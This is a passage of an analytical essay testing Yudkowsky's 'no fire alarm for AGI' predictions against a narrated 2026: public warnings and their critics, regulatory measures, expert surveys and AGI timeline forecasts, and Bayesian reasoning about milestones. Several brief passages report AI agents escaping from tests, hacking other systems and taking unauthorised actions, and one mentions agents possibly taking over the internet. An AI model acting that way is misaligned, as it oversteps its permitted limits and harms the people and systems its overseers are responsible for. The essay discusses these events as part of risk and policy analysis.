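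The warning also damaged Coxon's reputation. Marcus (2026) criticizes the warnings in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but defends Coxon against people who lied about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Prominent people still belittled those who spoke out, so Prediction 2 held through the autumn by the test set out for it. It held in a much weaker form, though, because ridicule no longer kept many people quiet.

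Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes asking at a book talk why activists against data centres have so little to do with those who fear extinction. The audience laughed, though the book was by a left-wing critic of the technology industry, so they were not a random sample of the public. Wennerberg accepts that the researchers believe what they say, but he thinks their calm puts people off. In his account, Hubinger announced a chance of human extinction in the tone of somebody sharing a fun fact, and Shlegeris heavily qualified his own estimate. Wennerberg writes that anyone who really expected a 10–50% chance of extinction next year would be out of his mind with fear.

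This is close to the smoke-filled room experiment, except that in 2026 the people giving the warnings were themselves calm, which may have made the warnings less convincing. Shouting would have made them look mad, as Wennerberg says Stop AI's protesters do, so it is hard to see what tone would have worked.

### Critics of the motive

Many critics suspected the companies of frightening people to make money. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. The critics had reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, Nolan reports, and OpenAI was planning its own share sale.

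Coxon fits this theory badly, because he gave up his Anthropic shares and told people not to trust the company. But his honesty does not show what motivates the executives he left behind. The more serious charge against them is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, had made this charge in response to Amodei's second essay. Karpf (2026) had raised a related worry in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and arguing that the industry should not police itself.

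*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the most advanced AI. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait, perhaps of 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

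It is reasonable to suspect regulatory capture, since a leading company could well benefit from rules that preserve the current ranking. Zuckerberg's opposition to the slowdown fits that suspicion, because his models were behind. But Musk was behind too, and his support for the slowdown counts against it. So do Amodei's positions on the federal law. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants the law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company writing rules for its own benefit would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The suspicion is a better argument for having Congress write the rules than for having none.

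### Critics of the danger

Other critics thought the warnings were wrong. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He regards self-improving AI as an old science-fiction idea that lets people avoid technical detail. He blames the Hugging Face attack on companies so obsessed with superintelligence that they took reckless risks, and compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway to see whether one could win a challenge.

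Newport may be right that important ideas are missing, but he is confident that there are "many, many" of them without naming a task that current methods will fail at. Yudkowsky complained about this kind of answer in 2017. Newport wrote this the same week that OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues more generally that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the case for danger requires no more than that. Models that are better at translation also tend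 to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training. Alexander adds that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple problems, and doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially.

Pinker's point about experiments is sound, and it is a reason to expect slower progress in fields like biology than in mathematics. It does not show that AI will stop below the human level, since people also have to learn from observation. His poor record on the pace of progress is a reason to discount his expectations about the next few years, but it has little bearing on the separate question of whether a very capable AI would want to harm anyone. In November, he returned to the subject in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

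### Whether this much dissent defeats common knowledge

These critics included the president of the United States, one of his advisers, a senior defence official and the head of one of the largest AI companies.

A belief isn't common knowledge just because a majority holds it. A senator who believes that AGI is near and that Congress should act will still hesitate if she thinks her colleagues disagree. Even if they all privately agree with her, she will hesitate if she thinks they don't know that about one another. When the president says publicly that the concern is exaggerated, every senator knows that the others have heard it, and nobody can assume that speaking up is safe. Prediction 1, that no unmistakable sign will come before a running AGI, therefore still held after September.

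The critics were divided, however. Newport denied that superintelligence was coming but still called for intervention against the companies trying to build it. Karpf wanted regulation because he did not trust Amodei. Marcus called talk of extinction absurd but thought that AI was already doing harm. If a fire alarm is a signal after which people agree that it is time to act, then several of these critics were responding as people do in a fire drill, supporting action while denying the danger. Yudkowsky himself argued that an alarm gets people to act even when they doubt there is a fire.

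Unlike people leaving a building after a fire alarm, those responding to the warnings did not all agree on what to do. Newport wanted companies to make useful products responsibly and let AI research continue, whereas Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a ban on superintelligence the week Coxon resigned.

American public opinion favoured caution well before 2026. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed one. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. In that survey, 64% wanted nobody to develop it, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable, and 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

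The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and "until proven safe" is an easy condition to agree to, so the first poll is the better guide to support for an actual pause. Both polls were too early to measure the effect of September's warnings. They also asked people only for their own opinions, and a pollster testing for common knowledge would also have to ask what people think everyone else believes. A large gap between people's own opinions and what they think others believe would be a sign of pluralistic ignorance.

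### Was it a badly reasoned panic?

Prediction 5 was that any general panic would rest on terrible reasoning, concern minor dangers and coincide only by chance with real progress. It did badly on all three points. The alarm of September 2026 was about extinction and loss of control, and it followed an attack by AI agents, a great advance in mathematics and signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Informed forecasts shortened further in November.

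Its supporters can say that most people never saw those reasons. Coxon's post, which Constantin reports had more than 150 million views, mainly told readers what AI developers believed, so the people it frightened were relying on testimony. That isn't terrible reasoning, because the witnesses had seen unreleased models and, like Fermi's team, had information that outsiders lacked. But the argument over marketing shows that many people still could not tell such insiders from enthusiasts, as Yudkowsky had expected.

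### Voluntary, proposed and binding measures

Governments did more in the three months after Coxon's resignation than they had in the months after the Hugging Face attack. Trump dismissed the concern in mid-September, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. The name overstates the contents, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. On 3 December Reuters reported the deadlines that six companies had accepted under the accord.

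| Measure | Kind | Content | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | By 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |
| Evaluators inside companies | Voluntary | Independent staff check safety practices at Anthropic and, to some extent, OpenAI | Begun by December 2026 |
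| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | A federal regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on the pace of progress | Discussion draft |
| "Manchester Compact" | Proposed | International agreement on human control, disclosure of risks and independent checks | During Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
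| EU AI Act | Binding | The European Commission can test general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
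| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

All three bills in Congress in December would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to the newsletter Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the kind of approval before release that Altman had called "disastrous" in May 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety requirements, according to ABC News, though that is a looser demand than approval before release.

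Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact. On 30 November he asked countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Amodei also credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, a small first step towards the international effort that the signatories of the July letter wanted.

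All four binding laws in the table predate Coxon's resignation. The warnings had so far produced promises and drafts. They may have made enforcement of existing law more likely, as Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. But the reason for the investigations was that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems, which is a warning shot rather than a forecast about AGI.

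### The law of continued failure

Autumn 2026 is a fairer test of Yudkowsky's law of continued failure than his essay's example of Social Security numbers, because the warnings that autumn were frequent and people knew what was at stake.

Anthropic let outside evaluators in within weeks of promising to, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of outside evaluation by early December. Both companies had also paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. These responses show that a strict version of the law, under which nobody learns anything, is wrong.

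There is much less evidence that anyone slowed down. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Anthropic released a new leading model on 9 November. Nine days later Google DeepMind, whose head had backed the September call, released its fourth model in seven weeks, by the count of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Altman had promised only that progress would be slower than it could have been, which outsiders cannot check. Without the warnings, the companies might have released more models or trained them faster.

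The SAFE AI Act's timing supports Yudkowsky better than its content does. Most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so they would start in July 2028 if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI agents might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027. He may be wrong by years, and laws usually take time to set up. But if the people asking for the law are right about the danger, most measures in the strongest bill with any bipartisan support would take effect after the danger they were meant to address had arrived.

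## How far experts agree on when AGI will arrive

How much an 18-month delay matters depends on when AGI arrives, and experts have given very different dates. In 2017 Yudkowsky did not expect experts ever to agree on the odds and know that they agreed. We can check this fairly directly, because surveys and published forecasts show what experts believe, and experts in one survey also said how much they thought they disagreed with their colleagues.

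### Two questions with answers 77 years apart

Yudkowsky's essay cites a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Of the 1,634 people contacted, all of whom had published at two leading conferences, 352 responded. Most estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the rest estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. On average, they gave a 50% chance of the first within 45 years and of the second within 122 years. Yudkowsky gives 44 and 121, perhaps because he was counting from 2017.

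An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had no real estimate and said what they felt they were supposed to say.

A less damning explanation is that the people who answered about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who had just said one job was a century from automation had to put "all occupations" at least that far away.

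The answers support this explanation up to a point. Respondents expected automating the job of AI researcher to take between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied, so much of the gap was there before they reached the last question. But it is odd to expect machines to do every task better than people by 2061 and yet be unable to do AI research until 2096 or later. Respondents who had studied in Asia even expected machines to take over all jobs (in 104 years) before they took over AI research (in 109), which is impossible. The order of the questions may mean that the researchers weren't just saying whatever sounded respectable, but it doesn't suggest that they had a worked-out forecast, and Yudkowsky's main complaint was that they had none.

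### The later surveys

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, about four times as many as in 2022. The table compares answers to the same two questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task: 10% chance by | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
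|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Another survey, from late 2019, used a slightly looser definition that required machines to do "every or almost every" human task. Its respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 (Horowitz 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*).

The expected date moved by about one year between 2016 and 2022, although language models beat the Winograd schemas and GPT-3 came out in that time. This matches Yudkowsky's prediction that opinion would stay roughly where it was. The date then moved by 13 years in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, which looks more like the steps that Grace expected.

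The dates in the table don't show that researchers agree. Each researcher gave three points on a probability curve, such as a 10% chance of AGI by one year and a 50% chance by another. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. If half the researchers were certain that AGI would arrive by 2030 and the other half were certain that it never would, the average would reach 50% in 2030 even though none of them would put the chance at 50%.

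The actual answers also varied widely. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. By 2023 the gap between Asia and everywhere else was 11 years. The wording of the question mattered even more. Respondents asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave answers that averaged 17 years. Those asked for the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years gave answers that implied 34 years. That difference is larger than the shift from 2022 to 2023. The shift was still real, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years that the 2022 survey found with both wordings combined.

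The 2023 survey also asked 671 researchers how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this date. Only 44% said "not much", while 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot, so most of them were aware that the field disagreed.

Their forecasts have since proved poor in at least one area, mathematics. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems, but it did both within three. That is a reason to think their forecast of 2047 was also too late, though mathematics may have been unusually easy to automate.

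Two expert surveys from 2025 can't go in the table because they asked different questions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a panel on the future of the field. About three quarters thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Because the question was about how to reach AGI, a researcher could have answered "unlikely" and still expected somebody to find a better method within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of more than 300 experts to choose between scenarios for 2030. They gave about a 23% chance to rapid progress, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days, and 28% to slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

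### From late 2025 to November 2026

Talk of imminent AGI was out of fashion in late 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had disappointed many people who expected a bigger jump. In October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AGI was about a decade away, which listeners found sobering. Anthropic had forecast "powerful AI", roughly a system as capable as a Nobel laureate in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Even Redwood Research, a safety organisation that takes the risk from AGI very seriously, put the chance of this by early 2027 at about 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

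Even the forecasters best known for short timelines had moved their forecasts later. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the same transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it somewhat further.

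Their timelines then shortened gradually. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed.

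On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. The update defines this as the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecast was a large change from August, when even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

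### How METR's assessment moved the forecasts

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason for the change was a report that the testing organisation METR published on 5 November, after its staff had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let the staff use its models for free.

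METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of the exact figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speedup, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Outsiders can see only one part of the evidence, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' were.

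Readers have to take the rest on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers go faster. That is plausible, and a company would also want to withhold such details for commercial reasons.

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's two estimates into a single estimate, a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress due to AI. Treating 80% of a doubling as 2^0.8 gives about the same figure, 1.74. They stress that speeding up progress this much is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. More productive researchers still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments, so a given gain in productivity normally produces a smaller gain in progress. In August, under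 the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of an increase this large by November was less than 4%.

They then projected the trend forward in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher, and their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Several of these methods start from data about the same company, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

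The result also depends on where the true speed-up falls within METR's range. If it is 1.3 and AI still accounts for 80% of it, the part due to AI is only about 1.23. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that year. A speed-up at the bottom of METR's range would therefore be hardly surprising, but if the true figure is at the top, even the new forecasts may be too cautious. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

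Mowshowitz was puzzled that the report surprised so many people. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for a new model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. In a second post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks whether people had really needed three people from METR before they could believe it.

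Apparently many of them had, and sensibly so, because METR, unlike a company that sells AI, had no interest in saying that the AI was powerful. Yudkowsky had doubted that outsiders could tell well-informed insiders from enthusiasts. METR partly solved that problem by sending in observers whom outsiders already trusted. Its report therefore lent authority to a judgement that people were reluctant to make on their own, which Grace describes as one function of a fire alarm. The news also reached well beyond specialists. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried it the same day.

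Outsiders could perhaps have trusted AI companies' forecasts a little more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, but only slightly. Anyone who had taken their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. But 18 months is a short test, and unusually fast progress during that time favours whoever was most optimistic at the start.

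### What each forecast is about

Others revised their dates in the same few weeks. Croxton reported that Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. On 13 November Patel announced that he had changed his mind too. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He cited AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason, so METR's report was not the only cause of the shift.

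Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected slower progress, did not join them. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

These dates are forecasts of different things, so the table shows what each person or group was predicting.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone beat the best human researchers working without AI | Likely during 2027 |
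| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% during 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
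| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI might take over AI research in 2027 but not replace every plumber and nurse until 2040, because robots, factories and customers change more slowly than software. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a treaty that delayed AGI until 2035 would not prove them wrong.

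But differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. In the November debate, Erdil's opponent put the odds of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than twice Erdil's estimate. Both had followed the field closely and had seen the same public evidence.

### Earlier dates without a consensus

Forecasts have clearly moved earlier, but it is harder to say whether they have converged. The forecasters in the table are fewer years apart than researchers were in 2016, when the averages for two continents differed by 44 years. The comparison is imperfect because the table covers a handful of well-known forecasters, while the 2016 figures come from a survey. Still, it is hard to find a serious forecaster in late 2026 who argues for a date as late as 2090.

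Relative to the time remaining, the forecasts have moved apart. Seventy-four years is about two and a half times as long as 30. Erdil expects full automation in 14 years, which is more than ten times as long as the wait for an AI that takes over research in 2027. This relative gap matters more for deciding what to do this year. A researcher who expected AGI in 30 years and one who expected it in 74 could both have reasonably started with the same slow, basic work on alignment. A government that expects AI to take over AI research next year has to decide immediately whether to intervene, while one that expects to wait until 2040 can pass a law and see how it works.

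The people who changed their timelines in November are also a small circle who read one another and were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who didn't know one another. The last surveys of the wider field came before the events of 2026, and many AI researchers may still hold the view that most respondents to the AAAI survey held in 2025. Mowshowitz, whose own timelines are short, has a section in his November round-up headed "There Are Many Skeptics". He also worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility.

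Prediction 3, that each breakthrough will leave it unclear how many more AGI requires, has therefore held up fairly well. Yudkowsky allowed that people might be able to say timelines were shortening, but predicted that they still would not know how long was left. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project had probably the most detailed public model of the remaining path to AGI. Three months later, events had taken a course that was very unlikely under that model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but could not reach a firm conclusion.

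The prediction has aged less well in one respect. If AI research were like repeated rolls of a twenty-sided die, the expected wait would never change. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected to wait 45 years, those surveyed in 2023 expected to wait 24, and several of the forecasters above now expect to wait one to four. They evidently think they have learned something from the evidence about when AGI will arrive. Many of them have also stopped basing their forecasts on the number of breakthroughs still needed. The AI Futures Project's methods extrapolate quantities that rise smoothly, such as how good AI is at choosing which experiments to run, and reach AGI without requiring a new idea. If AGI arrives when these forecasters expect, they will have seen it coming by a year or so, which is about as much warning as Yudkowsky thought the best-informed people could have. If it doesn't, they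 will have made another confident forecast that turned out wrong, and Prediction 3 will look stronger than it does now.

Prediction 6 was that saying AGI is 10 to 15 years away would become respectable only very near the end. By late 2025, one man was giving an estimate of a decade to calm people down. A year later, Erdil's median of 14 years, which is within Yudkowsky's range, makes him the sceptic in the debate. The forecast went from radical to conservative while experts were still arguing about what the signs meant, although Yudkowsky had thought it would take blatant signs to make it acceptable.

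The surveys suggest that the forecast of AGI in ten years was never as outlandish in private as it was in public. In 2016 the average researcher, answering confidentially, already gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people within nine years. "Maybe AGI is 10 years off" was a fair summary of that belief, if "maybe" is taken to mean a small chance. Yudkowsky was right that few researchers would have said it publicly. Some of the change since 2016 is therefore in what people are willing to say. The surveys show a smaller shift than public debate does, and they are the better guide to how much researchers' beliefs had changed by 2023.

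## Whether the prediction could have been shown false

Prediction 1, that no unmistakable sign will come before a running AGI, has survived every test so far, from the Winograd schemas to the Riemann hypothesis. That could mean Yudkowsky understood how people respond to evidence about AGI. It could also mean that no possible event would have counted against his prediction, in which case he deserves no credit for its survival.

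### The case that nothing could count against it

Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no sign "that everyone knows and agrees on". Almost nothing meets that standard. Some people still deny, after more than half a century, that astronauts walked on the Moon. If one dissenter is enough to make the prediction true, it could never have been shown false.

A disputed sign doesn't count against his prediction either. He classed disputed signs as smoke and wrote that smoke "is always going to be arguable", so every argument over a milestone seems to confirm the prediction.

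If nobody disputes a sign, a defender could say that any AI able to convince everybody must already be an AGI. Yudkowsky came close to saying this about an AI clever enough in conversation to impress leading researchers. Every sign is either disputed or undisputed, so a defender could answer any outcome with this reply or the one about disputed signs.

Yudkowsky also expected to reject any alarm that somebody else proposed. He wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people who proposed one would probably not convince him that they knew "anything prophetic about timelines". He may well have been right about the proposals, but his prediction is hard to show false if he also decides what counts as an alarm.

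### What would have counted

The reply about undisputed signs fails because whether a system is an AGI depends on what it can do, not on how many people it has convinced. Yudkowsky's essay describes an undisputed sign that comes decades before the event. In a comparison he borrowed from Stuart Russell, astronomers see an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. Nobody would say that the aliens had already arrived or feel silly for preparing.

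Something similar could have happened with AI. Suppose that in 2022 OpenAI had published a design for an AGI, its rivals and harshest critics had checked it and agreed that it would work by 2030, and governments had begun to prepare. Prediction 1 would then have been false before any AGI existed. This was always unlikely, so Yudkowsky earns only modest credit for saying that nothing like it would happen, but his prediction could still have been shown false.

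Predictions 4 to 6 are easier to refute. Anyone can count how many heads of AI companies dismiss the danger, check whether public alarm follows real advances, and note when it became respectable to say that AGI was ten years away. Critics can fairly answer that Yudkowsky risked little on Predictions 4 and 6, which come from his invented story. The story does not excuse the poor result of Prediction 5, about a badly reasoned panic. A defender would have to say that there has been no general panic yet.

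### Early refutation and late confirmation

A single clear alarm would refute Prediction 1, but no number of years without one can confirm it. Many accepted scientific claims have this form, such as that nothing travels faster than light. But confirmation of Prediction 1 would come too late to be of much use, since the essay was meant to help people decide whether to wait for an alarm.

Partial confirmation could come sooner, because Yudkowsky also said that there would be no accepted sign ten, five or two years before AGI. If AGI arrives in December 2028, the dates to check are December of 2018, 2023 and 2026, and he would have been right about all three. If AGI arrives in December 2040, the dates are December of 2030, 2035 and 2038, none of which has come yet. The same nine years are therefore good evidence for his prediction if AGI is two years away, but weak evidence if it is fourteen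 years away.

### Everyone, or enough people

People who disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right often have different standards of agreement in mind.

| Reading | What would refute it | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: no sign will bring unanimity | A sign after which no informed person still doubts that AGI is near | Very little, since people can act comfortably long before the last sceptic gives in |
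| Practical: no sign will bring enough agreement to make action socially safe | A sign after which people can call AGI near and act on it at no social cost, even if some still disagree | Anyone who waits for that safety before acting will wait too long |

The strict reading keeps the prediction from being shown false, but it also makes the prediction pointless. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to start work on alignment without waiting for permission, and a researcher with the support of 95% of her colleagues doesn't need the other 5% to do that. He also described the missing alarm as one that "lets people act without feeling nervous", so the practical test is whether people feel comfortable acting.

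The practical reading is hard to test because the social penalty is hard to measure. Nine days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone, the American sports and culture website The Ringer ran *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), a mock tournament of AI doomsday scenarios that called his resignation possibly the "greatest-ever convergence of Armageddon and LinkedIn". A joke like that is a small penalty, and people also joke about things they fully accept, such as death.

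A survey of what AI researchers believe, and of what they think their colleagues believe, would be a better measure. If a large majority expected AGI within five years and knew that they were the majority, that would be strong evidence against the practical reading as it applies to researchers, regardless of what politicians or comedians were saying.

The result could differ between groups. Yudkowsky was writing mainly about researchers, and by autumn 2026 the evidence against Prediction 2, about the fear of looking foolish, was stronger among them than in Washington. This difference matters less for Prediction 1, because the change came gradually and no single sign produced it.

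### How much a milestone shows about AGI

Yudkowsky wrote that Deep Blue's victory did teach people something "in a Bayesian sense" about progress in AI. An event supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more likely under the first than under the second. The invented numbers below illustrate this. In both rows, the observer initially gives a 20% chance that AGI is near, and AI has a 90% chance of having reached the milestone if AGI is near.

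| Chance of the milestone if AGI is not near | How strongly the milestone favours "near" | Observer's new probability that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 27% |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 69% |

The ratio in the middle column is 90% divided by the figure on its left. An observer who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 1.5 to 4 in the first row and 9 to 4 in the second. The second row roughly describes people who, before 1997, expected chess to require real progress towards AGI. Once they saw how Deep Blue worked, they had good reason to switch to the first row.

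Nobody can look up the figures in the left-hand column, because we have only one Earth to observe. Yudkowsky wrote that if we could watch a thousand Earths, we might find that a computer Go champion reliably comes ten years before AGI. Two careful people can therefore agree about what a machine has done, start from the same 20%, and end up at 27% and 69% without either making a mistake that the other can point to. This is a good reason to expect signs of AGI to stay disputed, even if nobody is afraid of looking foolish.

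The ratios for several milestones can be multiplied only if each milestone is fresh evidence once we know about the earlier ones. If so, ten milestones that each favoured "near" by 1.5 to 1 would together favour it by nearly 58 to 1, which would take the observer from 20% to about 94%. But large language models beat the Winograd schemas, passed the Turing test and won gold at the Olympiad. If that technique was bound to do all of this whether or not AGI was near, the later successes add nothing to the first, and the ratio stays at 1.5 to 1.

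The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Hardly anyone in 2020 thought GPT-3's successors were bound to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof was at least partly new evidence.

### What a dismissed milestone shows about the essay

People's reaction to a milestone might be evidence about Yudkowsky's theory even if the milestone itself reveals little about AGI. To find out, we need a rival theory that predicts a different reaction. Suppose the rival theory is that a strong enough milestone will bring consensus well before AGI. In the next table, which again uses invented numbers, a milestone counts as dismissed if no consensus follows it.

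| Milestone | Chance of dismissal on Yudkowsky's view | Chance of dismissal on the rival view | If people dismiss it | If consensus follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 99% | 95% | 1.04 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 5 to 1 for the rival |
| Strong | 99% | 30% | 3.3 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 70 to 1 for the rival |

Both theories predict that people will dismiss a weak milestone, so a dismissal is little evidence for one over the other. Even ten such dismissals would favour Yudkowsky's theory by only about 1.5 to 1, less than a single dismissal of a strong milestone would.

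The ten dismissals are not independent either. The same sceptics often dismiss each new milestone for the same reasons, and a public that has seen several supposed breakthroughs come to nothing will be slower to believe in the next. If the first dismissal made the other nine certain, all ten would provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio would fall back to 1.04 to 1.

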